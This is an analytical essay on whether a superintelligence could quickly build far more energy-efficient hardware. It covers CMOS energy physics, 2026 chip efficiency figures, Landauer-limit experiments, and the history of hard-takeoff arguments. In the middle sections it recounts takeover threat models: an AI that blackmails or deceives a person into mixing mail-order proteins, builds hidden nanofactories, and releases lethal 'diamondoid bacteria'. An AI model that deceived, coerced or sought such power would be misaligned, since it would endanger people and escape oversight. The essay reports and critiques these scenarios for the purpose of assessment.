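# Would superintelligence rapidly build far more efficient computing hardware?

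## What the claim says and the terms it needs

A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work. Some writers on the future of AI argue that a superintelligence would soon replace today's silicon chips with hardware that does thousands or millions of times more computation for the same energy. Proposals include computers whose working parts are single molecules that slide and block one another, and circuits that recover energy that ordinary circuits lose as heat. If such hardware came soon after the first superhuman AI, the AI could run on it and use the extra computation to improve itself further.

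A computing substrate is the physical medium and devices that carry out a computation. Silicon transistors are one substrate, and sliding molecular rods would be another. A hardware leap is a move to a new substrate that raises computation per joule by orders of magnitude within a short time. An order of magnitude (OOM) is a factor of ten, so three orders are a factor of 1,000 and six are a factor of a million. A doubling is only about 0.3 of an order, though it would halve the electricity cost of a given computation.

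The claim about hardware is part of a wider argument about the speed of AI progress. A hard takeoff, which much of the literature calls "foom", is a rise from roughly human-level to vastly superhuman AI within hours, days or weeks. The outer limit varies between definitions. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* summarises the one in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, which measures the clock time from a roughly human-level system to one far beyond the combined intellect of humanity. Bostrom's fast takeoff lasts minutes, hours or days. The LessWrong forum's page *AI takeoff* allows a hard takeoff to last months and contrasts it with a soft takeoff over years or decades. The difference between a week and several months matters a lot for hardware because it has to be manufactured.

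An AI's abilities depend partly on how much computation it has, so a sudden large increase in computation could speed up its self-improvement. In *Hard Takeoff*, the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) compared this effect to piling up uranium until a chain reaction sustains itself. The extra computation could come from a hardware leap, or from renting or taking over existing computers.

### Four steps

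The claim needs four things to be true:

1. Physics permits computers that use far less energy per operation than present ones.
2. Some substrate could realise a large part of that gain in a working computer.
3. A superhuman AI could design such computers and build them quickly, in useful numbers.
4. The gain would matter to the speed of takeoff.

Any of these can fail while the others hold. The laws of physics may allow a machine that no known material or process can produce. A device may work well in a laboratory and still need many years to reach mass production, whoever designed it. A much better computer may also arrive after improved software has made the AI far more capable than humans, which would be too late to explain the takeoff.

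Evidence for one step therefore gives little support to the others. In *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) estimate the answer while setting human constraints aside. Their estimate concerns what physics permits and leaves open which device would get there and when. They also separate three feedback loops: AI that writes better AI software, AI that designs better chips, and AI with robots that produces more chips. A hardware leap starts in the design loop, but a new design adds no computation until somebody manufactures it, so the claim also involves the production loop.

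The claim needs all four steps, so it can be no more probable than the least probable one. To take an arbitrary figure, if each step had a 75% chance, given the steps before it, the claim would have about a 32% chance. A low probability for the claim would not imply a low probability for hard takeoff, since software improvements might drive a takeoff on existing chips.

### Gates, transistors and CMOS

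A digital chip represents information as bits, each 0 or 1. On a wire, a voltage near zero usually stands for 0 and a voltage near the supply voltage stands for 1. A logic gate is a small circuit that takes one or more bits and produces another by a fixed rule. The NAND gate, for example, produces 0 when both inputs are 1, and produces 1 in the other three cases. Engineers can wire NAND gates together to add, multiply and store bits, and so to carry out any digital computation.

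Gates in turn consist of transistors, which act as electrically controlled switches. A voltage on one terminal of the transistor sets whether current can flow between two others. (The controlling terminal is also called a gate, an unlucky reuse of the word.)

CMOS, short for complementary metal–oxide–semiconductor, is the transistor technology behind almost all present chips. It is called complementary because it pairs two opposite kinds of transistor. The n-type conducts when its controlling voltage is high, and the p-type conducts when that voltage is low. The simplest CMOS gate, the inverter, uses one of each to turn a 0 into a 1 and a 1 into a 0. A low input turns on the p-type transistor, which connects the output to the power supply, and a high input turns on the n-type, which connects the output to ground. One of the two transistors is off in either state, so hardly any current runs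 from supply to ground while the gate holds its value. Older circuit families lacked this property, and CMOS overtook them in the 1980s.

### Where a chip's energy goes

A CMOS gate uses most of its energy when its output changes. The output wire and the transistors attached to it store electric charge, and engineers express how much they store per volt as a capacitance, C. To raise the output from 0 to the supply voltage V, the circuit draws an energy of CV² from the supply. Half of this turns into heat on the way, in the transistor that conducts the current. The other half sits on the wire as stored energy until the output drops back to 0, and then it turns into heat too. One full cycle from 0 to 1 and back thus costs CV². For a whole chip the switching power is

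P = αCV²f

where C is now the total capacitance, f is the clock frequency and α is the fraction of that capacitance which goes through a cycle at each tick of the clock. The voltage enters as a square, so halving it cuts the switching energy to a quarter. It also makes the transistors slower.

Leakage is the current that flows through transistors while they are off. A transistor has a threshold voltage at which it turns on, and below the threshold its current shrinks exponentially without reaching zero. To keep transistors fast at a lower supply voltage, designers have to lower the threshold too, and leakage then grows exponentially. This is why they cannot simply keep cutting the voltage to save switching energy. Leakage also continues while a powered circuit is idle.

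Moving data uses energy for the same reason that switching does, since a signal has to charge the wire it travels along. The wires that carry data within and between chips are called the interconnect. Longer wires have more capacitance, so fetching a number from a separate memory chip takes much more energy than fetching one stored beside the circuit that will multiply it. Improving the transistor does not by itself shorten these wires.

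### FLOP per joule and the present baseline

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in a binary version of scientific notation. The computation in today's AI models consists largely of these operations. Chip makers quote speeds in FLOPS, or floating-point operations per second. One petaFLOPS is 1e15 FLOPS (a 1 followed by fifteen zeros). One watt is one joule per second, so dividing a chip's FLOPS by its power in watts gives its FLOP per joule.

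A chip's FLOP per joule depends on numerical precision, the number of bits that represent each number. Four bits can represent only 16 different values, while sixteen bits can represent 65,536. Multiplying shorter numbers takes fewer gates, and moving them takes less energy. A chip can therefore do far more operations per joule at 4 bits than at 16, so a figure for FLOP per joule means little unless the precision is given.

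A current example is the Maia 200, an accelerator (a chip specialised for AI arithmetic) that Microsoft (2026) introduced in January 2026 for running finished AI models. Microsoft's *Maia 200* post gives it over 140 billion transistors, over 10 petaFLOPS at 4-bit precision and over 5 petaFLOPS at 8-bit precision, within a power budget of 750 watts. The division is short:

- at 4 bits, 1e16 FLOP per second ÷ 750 W ≈ 1.3e13 FLOP per joule;
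- at 8 bits, 5e15 FLOP per second ÷ 750 W ≈ 6.7e12 FLOP per joule.

One operation therefore uses about 75 femtojoules at 4 bits and 150 at 8 bits (a femtojoule is 1e-15 joules). These are peak figures for the chip alone, excluding the rest of the server, the network and the cooling.

The Rubin chip, which NVIDIA (2026) announced in the same month, allows a check at a larger scale. NVIDIA does not disclose the chip's power consumption, according to HWCooling's *Nvidia unveils its most powerful GPU yet*, but NVIDIA's specification page describes a 100-megawatt site with 40,000 of the chips. That is 2,500 watts per chip, including its share of everything else in the site.

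| Precision | Maia 200, chip alone | Rubin, 100-megawatt site |
|---|---|---|
| 4-bit | 1.3e13 FLOP per joule | 1.4e13 FLOP per joule |
| 8-bit | 6.7e12 | 7e12 |
| 16-bit | – | 1.6e12 |

The Rubin column uses NVIDIA's "dense" rates. The company also quotes a "sparse" 4-bit rate, which counts the multiplications by zero that the chip skips and would raise the first entry to 2e13. The site totals are the peak rate of one chip times 40,000, so they hold only if every chip runs at its peak at the same time.

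Present hardware performs about 1e13 FLOP per joule at 4-bit precision and peak speed. It reaches about 0.7 of that figure at 8 bits and about a sixth at 16 bits. Davidson and colleagues also put present chips at about 1e13, but they compare this with a physical ceiling they calculate for 8-bit numbers. On the 2026 figures, the mismatch in precision changes the comparison by less than 0.2 of an order of magnitude, which is small compared with the gaps in dispute.

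Real programs often fall short of the peak because the arithmetic circuits sit idle until data arrives. The Maia 200 can fetch 7 terabytes per second from its main memory. An 8-bit number occupies one byte, so the chip has to use each number about 700 times to keep its arithmetic circuits fully busy. A program that reuses its numbers less than this leaves some of the circuits idle while the chip still draws power. NVIDIA's technical description of Rubin likewise attributes the speed of modern AI workloads to computation, memory and communication together.

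Chipmakers also advertise efficiency in units closer to what customers buy, such as tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes. NVIDIA promises up to ten times more tokens per megawatt from Rubin systems than from the previous Blackwell generation, though the 4-bit training rate of a single chip rose only 3.5-fold. Tokens per megawatt also depends on memory, networking and software, so the tenfold figure doesn't measure progress in FLOP per joule.

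### Three meanings of "more efficient"

A "more efficient" computer may mean one that uses less energy per operation, has faster individual devices, or does more total computation for a given budget. Suppose a new kind of gate uses a thousandth of the energy per operation of a CMOS gate but takes a thousand times as long to switch. Matching the output of an old chip would take a thousand times as many gates, so whether a given budget buys more or less total computation depends on what the new gates cost to make.

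Speed is a separate consideration in takeoff arguments because some reasoning must proceed one step at a time, and running more machines in parallel does not shorten it. Yudkowsky compared the speed, not the energy use, of processors and neurons. A processor of his day had a 2-gigahertz clock, while neurons fire perhaps a hundred times per second. He suspected that a medium-sized computer cluster could do serial reasoning much faster than a person, even with less total computing power.

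Total computation depends on energy and on money. The online essay *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* writes this down as a formula in which the smaller of two products caps an AI's intelligence:

- intelligence per FLOP × FLOP per joule × joules available;
- intelligence per FLOP × FLOP per dollar × dollars available.

Better software raises both products, but a gain in FLOP per joule raises only the one that contains energy. In the 100-megawatt site, a thousandfold cut in the energy use of all the equipment, at the same speed and price, would reduce the power draw to 0.1 megawatts and leave the amount of computation unchanged. To get a thousand times more computation, the owner would need 40 million chips instead of 40,000. A hardware leap is defined by energy per operation, but its effect on takeoff depends largely on total computation. How much a leap increases total computation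 depends on the price of chips and how many the factories can make.

### Nanotechnology as computer and as factory

The term "nanotechnology" comes up often in this debate. In a loose sense it already covers present chips, whose features measure some tens of nanometres or less. In takeoff arguments, the word usually means machinery that builds objects with atomic precision. Such machinery might use molecular assemblers, proposed machines that would press molecules together at chosen points so that they bond there.

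Molecular machinery could be used to make computers, which is the use that matters for a hardware leap. It could also be used as a weapon or as a general factory for almost any product, which would give an AI power over the physical world even if the AI never thought any faster. Conversely, a narrow process that made excellent molecular logic gates might be unable to make anything else. *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* covers both uses. It describes foom as ending with an AI that disempowers humanity or takes it apart for its atoms, and it separately discusses whether nanotechnology could supply the orders of magnitude of hardware improvement that a rapid takeoff might need.

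## Nanotechnology and new hardware in classic hard-takeoff arguments

Writers who argued for a hard takeoff have described molecular machinery as a way both to build computers for the AI and to give it power over the physical world. The relative emphasis on these two uses has shifted over the years.

### Early versions

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer K. Eric Drexler popularized the idea of molecular assemblers. He connected it to automated engineering, in which software designs a product from a description. Drexler expected assemblers to build brain-like computers about a million times faster than neurons, and he expected engineering software on these computers to design new technology at a similar pace. In this account, nanotechnology comes before the fastest AI and supplies its computing power. The AI researcher Marvin Minsky used a long timescale in the book's foreword,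 writing that once people can stack atoms, fifty years could bring more change than all the time since the late Middle Ages.

Yudkowsky's essay *Staring into the Singularity* (1996) began instead from the growth of computing speed. In its opening lines, quoted in *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity* (Papworth, 2005), Yudkowsky notes that computing speed doubles every two years and then supposes that AIs do the research. Each doubling still takes two years of work, but the AIs do that work faster each time. If they start at human speed, the first doubling takes two years, the second one year and the third six months. The series 2 + 1 + ½ + … adds up to 4, so in theory computing speed grows without limit within four years. The calculation assumes that finished designs become working chips as fast as the AIs can think.

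Doug Jones, who worked for a rocket company, questioned this assumption in a June 1999 mailing list post, *Re: Singularity in 18 months?* (Jones, 1999). He granted that an AI could improve its own software and might design chips very quickly. But even a prototype chip took several weeks to pass through the factory, so he thought computing power would double at most about once a month. Much faster production would need a new kind of factory, which people would have to build. At one doubling a month, a thousandfold gain takes ten months, which is very fast for the chip industry but too slow for a hard takeoff.

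Yudkowsky (1999) replied the same day in *Re: Singularity in 18 months?*, suggesting a way to build hardware without a chip factory. One could email a DNA sequence to a supplier, receive the DNA by post and have a machine make the protein it encodes, all in about a week. He also mentioned that somebody had connected a scanning tunnelling microscope, which can push single atoms around, to the internet.

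Jones (1999), in *Hardware fab latency/protein processors*, objected that nobody was remotely close to making a microprocessor out of DNA or protein. Yudkowsky replied that he had not meant protein processors. In *Re: Proteins and processors* (1999), he responded to a participant who had said that chemists could efficiently synthesise chains of fewer than about 50 amino acids, but that a protein of 500 had to be grown in a biological system, with unpredictable yields and a lot of purification. Yudkowsky imagined a visitor from eight million years in the future with a backpack full of data discs. The first disc describes proteins that form an assembler. This assembler builds others out of diamondoid, which in nanotechnology proposals means any stiff, strongly bonded solid like diamond. The diamondoid assemblers then build "massive quantum computers", which is the only step that adds computation.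 He said he was no specialist in nanotechnology and did not know how plausible these steps were.

A 1998 message from the same circle, *Re: The Singularity*, predicted that a desktop-sized device would soon be enough to start a self-copying molecular machine, given the right knowledge. It said that even a new superintelligence could do this in a few days, and would then have "basically optimal hardware" that multiplied exponentially. In Yudkowsky's *Re: Singularity?* (1999), a computer network, AI code and a badly secured nanotechnology laboratory are enough to bring about the Singularity before anyone has time to panic.

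Yet Yudkowsky did not think a takeoff needed new hardware to begin. In another message, *Re: Singularity: The Moore's Law Argument*, he wrote that humanity's resources would suffice with no technical improvement in any field but his own, given a substantial fraction of the internet's computers. *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1999) proposed running the final program on rented supercomputers. It described nanotechnology mainly as the technology most likely to wipe out humanity, so AI developers had to succeed before it arrived, preferably by 2010.

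### The mail-order protein route

The best-known version is in Yudkowsky's chapter *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008). It has five steps.

1. The AI solves the protein folding problem. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. The AI has to work backwards, from the functions it wants to the DNA sequences that encode suitable proteins.
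2. The AI emails the sequences to laboratories that make DNA and proteins to order. Some of these, Yudkowsky noted, advertised a turnaround of 72 hours.
3. A person whom the AI has paid, blackmailed or deceived receives the vials and mixes the contents under specified conditions.
4. The proteins join into a primitive molecular machine that works in liquid and takes instructions from outside. The model is the ribosome, the part of a cell that builds proteins from genetic instructions. Yudkowsky suggested that a speaker attached to the beaker could send the instructions as patterns of sound.
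5. This machine builds a more capable one, which builds a better one again, until the AI has molecular nanotechnology that can copy itself.

The 1999 version spelled out the change of material in the last step, from soft protein to stiff diamondoid.

The first four steps give the AI no extra computation, because it does the design work on the computer it already has and the vials contain no processors. Computation can increase after the fifth step if the AI uses its new machines to build computers, but the 2008 route stops before that point. Its stated aim is "rapid infrastructure", a way to act on the physical world quickly and at large scale. The AI would no longer have to wait for human workers or suppliers, and it could rearrange the matter of the solar system without needing robot armies or blackmail.

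Yudkowsky put the total at perhaps a week from when a "fast intelligence" could first solve protein folding. He imagined this AI thinking a million times faster than a person, which he thought was physically possible partly because of an estimate of how much energy the brain wastes. At that speed, it would do about 19,000 years of human thinking in a week. Some very fast hardware would therefore already exist when the week began. A slower AI would wait just as long for deliveries by post but could do far less design work while it waited.

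The chapter discusses nanocomputers in other arguments. Yudkowsky wrote that molecular nanotechnology could probably produce a desktop computer with more processing power than all living human brains combined. He used this to argue against the idea that scanned and upgraded human minds would arrive before AI, since the scanning would probably require nanotechnology, which would provide more than enough computing power to build an AI first. He also wanted safe AI to come before nanotechnology, because huge nanocomputers might make AI easier to build without making it easier to build safely. In this argument, human engineers make the hardware leap before the takeoff, and it helps somebody create the first dangerous AI.

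### Hanson's objection and Yudkowsky's reply

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the blog posts in which the economist Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky debated the speed of takeoff in late 2008. Hanson asked what would justify believing that a small group with self-improving tools could overtake the rest of the world.

Hanson's test case was Douglas Engelbart, who invented the computer mouse. In 1962 Engelbart proposed computer tools that would help his team build better tools, and by 1968 the team could demonstrate hypertext and video conferencing. The team had a powerful technology, a long lead and an explicit plan for self-improvement. But it never became radically productive, even at improving its own tools, and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson argued that most tools need thousands of small insights as well as key ideas, and that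 these small insights usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users. He did not think Engelbart had missed a few key ideas.

Hanson also argued that futurists underestimate how much each part of a modern economy depends on the others. Besides controlling atoms, Drexler's self-contained manufacturing plants would have to automate quality control, waste management and error recovery within a single device. Hanson thought this would take AI far beyond what then existed. He expected factories to become more precise and automated slowly, with no sudden nanotechnology revolution.

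Yudkowsky accepted much of the diagnosis of Engelbart but concluded that self-improvement can take off only when most of the process happens in one place. If a group produces only 1% of the progress it uses, a 50% improvement in its own work speeds up the whole by just 0.5%. The rest of the progress Engelbart used came from chip makers, power companies and other outsiders whose work he could not improve.

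Yudkowsky argued that a nanofactory would contain its own supply chain, because a machine that can build things from atoms can get an unlimited supply of perfectly made spare parts from its surroundings and produce its own solar cells for energy. He contrasted this with sending a modern computer back to 1950. The recipient could not conquer the world with it, because the computer industry depends on a supply chain of chip factories, but a nanofactory with a library of designs might be enough.

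Yudkowsky made large concessions in his reply. He found it believable that nanotechnology would develop gradually, without any state or company ever gaining a sudden advantage. Machines might make 25% of their own parts, then 90%, then 99%, and still need one expensive chip from outside. Being able to copy machines would also not provide designs for weapons. He expected gradual progress mainly because engineering would remain difficult even after manufacturing was solved. He considered Drexler's technical assumptions conservative except about debugging, where Drexler assumed that parts fail visibly, immediately and without side effects.

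Brain emulations, which are human minds run as software, bring more computation into this part of the debate. Yudkowsky imagined a world that already has nanocomputers when one team completes the first working emulations, a day ahead of its rivals. The emulations might run at 10,000 times human speed, so they would do more than a year of research in an hour. After an hour they might reach 100,000 times human speed, and after another hour a million. When Hanson asked how fast the factories in this story would have to multiply, Yudkowsky answered that the scenario did not depend on production, because a cubic metre of nanocomputers and a megawatt of electricity would be about enough, and they would already exist.

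Yudkowsky acknowledged that the scenario would fail if the emulations came before the nanocomputers, because the first emulations would then run at perhaps a hundredth of human speed and give nobody a special advantage. Hanson similarly allowed that a group could gain enormous wealth if it completed the last piece of brain modelling when the necessary computers already cost far less than human wages. Both were describing what Yudkowsky called an overhang, a stock of computing power that nobody yet knows how to use well. In these scenarios, a hardware leap increases the danger because it happens before the software is ready.

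Yudkowsky and Hanson also argued about whether automation leads to self-sufficiency. Yudkowsky expected a gradual trend, as in DNA sequencing, with human operators looking after ever larger systems until, in some cases, no operators are needed. Hanson pointed out that highly automated factories could still specialise and ship parts to one another. Yudkowsky countered that computers seldom send hard calculations to distant special-purpose machines, even though sending information costs almost nothing. He admitted that this proved nothing about factories.

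Hanson's evidence is about human teams. An AI running as many thousands of expert copies might itself produce the small insights that a human team gets from a wider community, so Engelbart's failure is weaker evidence that the AI would fail. Until it had a nanofactory, it would still need equipment, materials and test results from outside. Yudkowsky's reply describes the advantage of owning a nanofactory but doesn't explain how a single AI would get one alone. On ordinary chips, the two were closer than their conclusions suggest. Yudkowsky wrote that putting a better chip into production requires a new factory, so a 50% improvement in the laboratory usually leads to nothing more than a news item. Jones had raised much the same difficulty nine years earlier.

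The economist Bryan Caplan sided with Hanson in a post for Econlib (2013), arguing that self-reinforcing processes in the real world eventually level off. A reader replied that they need not level off near the human range. That is correct, but it doesn't show how fast the process would be.

### The argument since 2013

The debate volume also reprints Yudkowsky's paper *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), which gives the order of events more clearly than his earlier work. In its scenario, an AI first makes large gains by using its existing computing power better or by renting more. The paper excludes new chip factories from this stage because they involve a long, unavoidable delay. Self-improvement might last for years or only seconds. At some point the AI can solve protein structure prediction and build nanotechnology, or use atomic force microscopes (which scan a surface with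 a very fine tip) to make tools for building small structures. It then has "great material capability" and can quickly obtain vast computing resources.

Yudkowsky justified the order by comparing rates of return. If the gains can be reinvested, an investment that grows by a factor of 1.001 every hour is far better than one that multiplies a hundredfold in a year, because it grows about 6,300-fold over the same year. An AI would therefore improve its code until the gains ran out, and would aim for the protein threshold rather than build chip factories. As in 1999, nanotechnology is supposed to remove the wait for hardware, but here it does so only once the AI is already very capable.

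Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) repeats the mail-order scenario in its chapter on how an AI might take over. The AI prepares in secret and then acts openly, perhaps with hidden nanofactories that produce nerve gas or tiny robots. Bostrom discusses extra computation elsewhere, mainly through the idea of a "hardware overhang", in which enough computers may already exist when the right software appears to run many copies of it or run it very fast.

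Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022) used the protein route only as a means of attack. The mixed proteins form a first nanofactory, which makes machinery that produces "diamondoid bacteria". These live on sunlight and air, spread through the atmosphere, enter people's blood and kill everyone at the same moment. The essay gives no fixed time for reaching this stage, and the bacteria do no computing for the AI. Yudkowsky said that fewer critics doubted the first step after AlphaFold 2, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins from their sequences. Whether proteins could build the diamondoid machines is a separate question of chemistry.

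The 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and the AI-safety researcher Nate Soares, still includes tiny machines but relies less on a single method of building them. *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, part of the book's online supplement, uses biological machinery as a guide to what a smarter-than-human AI might build. One example is kinesin, a protein that walks along fibres inside cells at up to 200 steps per second. The AI would again use the technology to act on the world.

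The supplement is more cautious about speed than the 2008 chapter. Another of its pages, *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, accepts that minds thinking a thousand times faster than people would not necessarily produce technology a thousand times faster. It gives the example of a shopper who spends two hours riding a horse to and from the store and one hour inside. A car ten times faster than the horse cuts the trip from 180 minutes to 72, making it only 2.5 times faster. Experiments correspond to the hour in the store, although a better mind may learn more from each one and run more of them in parallel.

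A current version of the argument places nanotechnology even later. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) quotes the forecaster Ajeya Cotra, who expects a vast population of superhuman AIs to develop technologies such as molecular nanotechnology "a year or two" into the process. In her forecast, the AIs have already designed more powerful successors by then, so nanotechnology results from fast AI progress and isn't needed to start it.

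### The "lower bound" defence

Yudkowsky called the scenario in *AGI Ruin* his "lower-bound model" of how a powerful AI would kill everyone. He meant that a superintelligence could do at least this much and would probably find something better. The 2008 chapter had already described its route as just one he had thought of, and suggested that an AI with thousands of subjective years to spend might find a better one. If one path was blocked, the AI would choose another. The 2025 book's passage on biotechnology, quoted in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025), likewise adds "or whatever else it would do".

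This is a fair answer to some criticisms. A beginner can expect to lose to a chess grandmaster without being able to predict the moves. Similarly, refuting the loudspeaker on the beaker would be pointless, because the AI could send its instructions in some other way. The defence also suits Yudkowsky's original purpose, since people who design safe AI can sensibly overestimate its abilities. He called absolute power "a conservative engineering assumption" for them, because if an AI would hurt people when given unlimited abilities, something is wrong with its design.

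In a forecast, the same assumption is the opposite of conservative, because a lower bound on what an AI can do holds only if the AI can do it. If no protein machine can build the stiffer machines that come next, the scenario sets no bound, leaving only the general expectation that a superintelligence would find another way. Listing more alternatives strengthens that expectation only if they do not all depend on the same doubtful step. Ten independent routes with a 5% chance each would give about a 40% chance that at least one works. If all ten need the same kind of assembler, and that assembler has a 5% chance of being possible, the chance that any of them works is at most 5%.

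The defence also does not support the one-week timescale, which depends on details that its proponents treat as replaceable. An AI might eventually be able to build molecular machines but still need years of experiments to do so.

The gap is widest for computing hardware. An AI that wanted to kill people could use an engineered virus instead of nanotechnology, so the argument that it would be dangerous doesn't depend on nanotechnology. But the claim that it would rapidly build more efficient hardware requires a way to make working computers, which a virus doesn't provide.

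Barnett and colleagues argue that no observation could refute Yudkowsky and Soares's theory. They are mainly criticizing the book's claims about AIs' motives, but the criticism also applies to a scenario whose defenders can replace any step that fails. It is a weaker criticism of the hardware claim, because people can calculate the physical limits, measure how much energy prototypes use and time how long a new device takes to reach production.

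## How much efficiency physics leaves to be gained

Estimates of how much more energy-efficient computers could become range from about 200 times, for CMOS chips, to several million times, based on a physical limit on any machine that erases information. This limit also applies to the brain, but researchers disagree about how far the brain is from it.

### The Landauer limit

In 1961 Rolf Landauer of IBM argued that erasing information must release heat. His argument uses entropy, a measure of how many states a system might be in. A system with W equally likely states has an entropy of k ln W, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38e-23 joules per kelvin. For a memory that holds one bit, the argument has four steps.

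1. The memory is equally likely to hold 0 or 1. It has two possible states, so its entropy is k ln 2.
2. Erasing the bit means setting it to 0 whatever it held before. One possible state remains, and the entropy is k ln 1, which is zero.
3. Under the second law of thermodynamics, the total entropy of the memory and its surroundings cannot fall on average. The memory has lost k ln 2, so the surroundings must gain at least that much.
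4. Surroundings at temperature T gain entropy by absorbing heat, and the heat equals T times the entropy gained. The erasure therefore releases at least kT ln 2.

At 300 kelvin (27 °C), erasing one bit takes at least 1.38e-23 × 300 × 0.693, or about 2.9e-21 joules. One joule can erase at most 3.5e20 bits.

Logic gates lose information too. A 1 at the output of a NAND gate could have come from any of three inputs. *Back to the Future* (Frank, 2018) points out that ordinary CMOS gates also overwrite their previous output each time they compute a new one. Even an inverter, whose input can be inferred from its output, loses energy this way.

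### Experimental tests

In *Information and thermodynamics*, Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto (2015) made a one-bit memory from a silica bead two micrometres across, suspended in water. A laser switching rapidly between two spots trapped the bead, which represented 0 in the left spot and 1 in the right. To erase the bit, they lowered the energy barrier between the spots, moved the water cell so that the flow dragged the bead to the left, and raised the barrier again.

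They ran each version of this procedure a few hundred times and averaged the heat released. Slower erasures released less heat, and the excess over the theoretical limit was inversely proportional to the duration. Extrapolating to an infinitely slow erasure gave 0.72 kT, compared with the limit of 0.693 kT, and each measurement had an uncertainty of about 0.15 kT. The limit applies only to the average, and some individual runs released less heat because random collisions with water molecules pushed the bead in the right direction.

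The energy used in these results depends heavily on the speed of erasure. Even for an erasure lasting ten seconds, the fitted curve gives about 1.5 kT, roughly twice the limit. A smaller device with less friction would come much closer to the limit at the same speed, but computers need erasures that take nanoseconds or less.

Other researchers have tested different memories. *Experimental verification of Landauer's principle in erasure of nanomagnetic memory bits* (2014) used tiny magnets, which are closer to practical hardware than a bead in water. *Feedback traps for virtual potentials* (2016) measured both the work put into an erasure and the heat released. *Work as a function of protocol duration for the efficient erasure* (2026) cites further experiments on superconducting circuits and a micromechanical oscillator. A review, *Physical Foundations of Landauer's Principle* (2019), describes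 a test of the other half of the principle, in which researchers moved electric charge slowly through a resistor without erasing information and released much less heat than kT ln 2. The limit is therefore well supported, and the dispute is over how close a useful computer could get to it.

### From erasures to operations

In what they call a rough research note, Davidson and colleagues convert the limit of 3e20 erasures per joule into FLOP per joule. An 8-bit operation takes in two 8-bit numbers and puts out one, so it erases at least 8 bits, which they round up to 10 to allow for intermediate steps. Dividing 3e20 by 10 gives 3e19 FLOP per joule, about 6.5 orders of magnitude above the present 1e13.

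Ten erasures is a reasonable minimum for the operation as a whole, but an ordinary multiplier uses many small gates that each overwrite a result. A standard 8-bit multiplier has 64 AND gates, 48 full adders (circuits that add three bits) and 8 half adders (which add two). At about five gates per full adder and two per half adder, that is about 320 gates in total. Handling the exponents, rounding the result and storing it require more, so 1,000 erasures per operation is a reasonable round estimate for conventional logic.

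*Thermodynamics of computing with circuits* (2018) gives a more general reason why separate gates use more energy than a single process that does the whole computation at once. A mass-produced gate can't be tuned to the mix of 0s and 1s it will receive in every circuit. Each gate also acts on only a few of the circuit's bits, so it can't exploit how those bits depend on others elsewhere.

Reliability adds a second large energy requirement. An energy barrier keeps a stored bit in place, but random thermal motion occasionally carries the bit over it. For a barrier of height E, the chance of a crossing at each opportunity is roughly e^(−E/kT). The bead experiment fits this formula well. The bead jumped about every 10 seconds over a barrier of 2.2 kT and about every 3,000 seconds over one of 8 kT, a ratio of about 300, compared with a predicted ratio of about 330.

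With a barrier of only kT ln 2, the chance of an error is one half and the memory is useless. A chip with 100 billion transistors that each switch a billion times a second has 1e20 opportunities for an error every second. With 40 kT barriers, it would make about 400 errors a second. At 60 kT it would make about one every two weeks, and at 100 kT practically none. *Simulation of reversible molecular mechanical logic gates and circuits* (Seet, Ouldridge and Doye, 2022) cites 100 kT as an estimated lower bound for switching a CMOS transistor.

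The table shows what these two corrections do to the ceiling for an 8-bit operation at 300 kelvin.

| Assumption | Energy per operation | FLOP per joule | Gain over 1e13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 erasures at kT ln 2 | 2.9e-20 J | 3.5e19 | 6.5 OOM |
| 1,000 erasures at kT ln 2 | 2.9e-18 J | 3.5e17 | 4.5 OOM |
| 1,000 erasures at 100 kT | 4.1e-16 J | 2.4e15 | 2.4 OOM |

The last row is only about 240 times the present baseline. Counting gates removes a factor of 100, and reliable switching another factor of about 144. Together they account for the difference of roughly four orders of magnitude between a computer built in the present way and an idealised machine.

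That idealised machine would have to turn 16 bits into 8 without overwriting anything along the way, and then erase the surplus slowly and reliably at almost the minimum energy. It could avoid overwriting by using reversible gates inside the multiplier and undoing the intermediate results instead of erasing them. Davidson and colleagues present 3e19 as a ballpark limit for non-reversible computing, but a machine that came near it would probably need mostly reversible logic.

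The 240-fold figure is only an illustration. AI programs can tolerate some errors, so a chip for them might need less than 100 kT per switch, which would allow a larger gain. But *Attojoule Optoelectronics for Low-Energy Information Processing and Communications* (Miller, 2016) warns that energies much below 10 attojoules (1e-17 joules, or about 2,400 kT) would cause serious problems with random fluctuations in digital logic as currently practised. At 10 attojoules per switch and a thousand switches per FLOP, a chip could perform 1e14 FLOP per joule, only ten times the baseline.

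### Epoch AI's estimate for CMOS

The figure of 200 comes from the research organisation Epoch AI. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, add up the energy that an efficient future chip would spend on its transistors and on its wires:

E = Q × N + c × L × N × V²

Q is the energy per transistor switch and N is the number of switches per operation. The second term is the CV² energy used to charge and discharge wires, where c is the capacitance per metre, L is the length of wire per switch and V is the voltage. The model assumes one charged wire for every switch. It covers 4-bit operations because they give the most optimistic ceiling.

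- Q runs from 3e-20 to 1e-18 joules, or about 7 to 240 kT, based on earlier studies of reliable switching.
- N runs from 30 to 3,000. A bare 4-bit multiplier needs about 300 transistors, of which perhaps a tenth switch at a time. The upper end allows for ten times as much circuitry and for every transistor switching.
- L runs from 12.5 to 190 nanometres, based on how small transistors might become.
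- c runs from today's value down to a tenth of it.
- V runs from 0.1 to 0.6 volts. Theory permits 36 millivolts, but a transistor would then carry only about four times more current when on than when off, and Ho and colleagues judged that the necessary error correction would cancel the gain.

They checked the allowance for extra circuitry against NVIDIA's H100 chip, which has about 148,000 transistors for every 16-bit operation it performs per clock tick. Even if only a third of those transistors are used for these operations, that is about ten times as many as a simple 16-bit multiplier needs. They left out leakage after calculating that it would be small in most cases.

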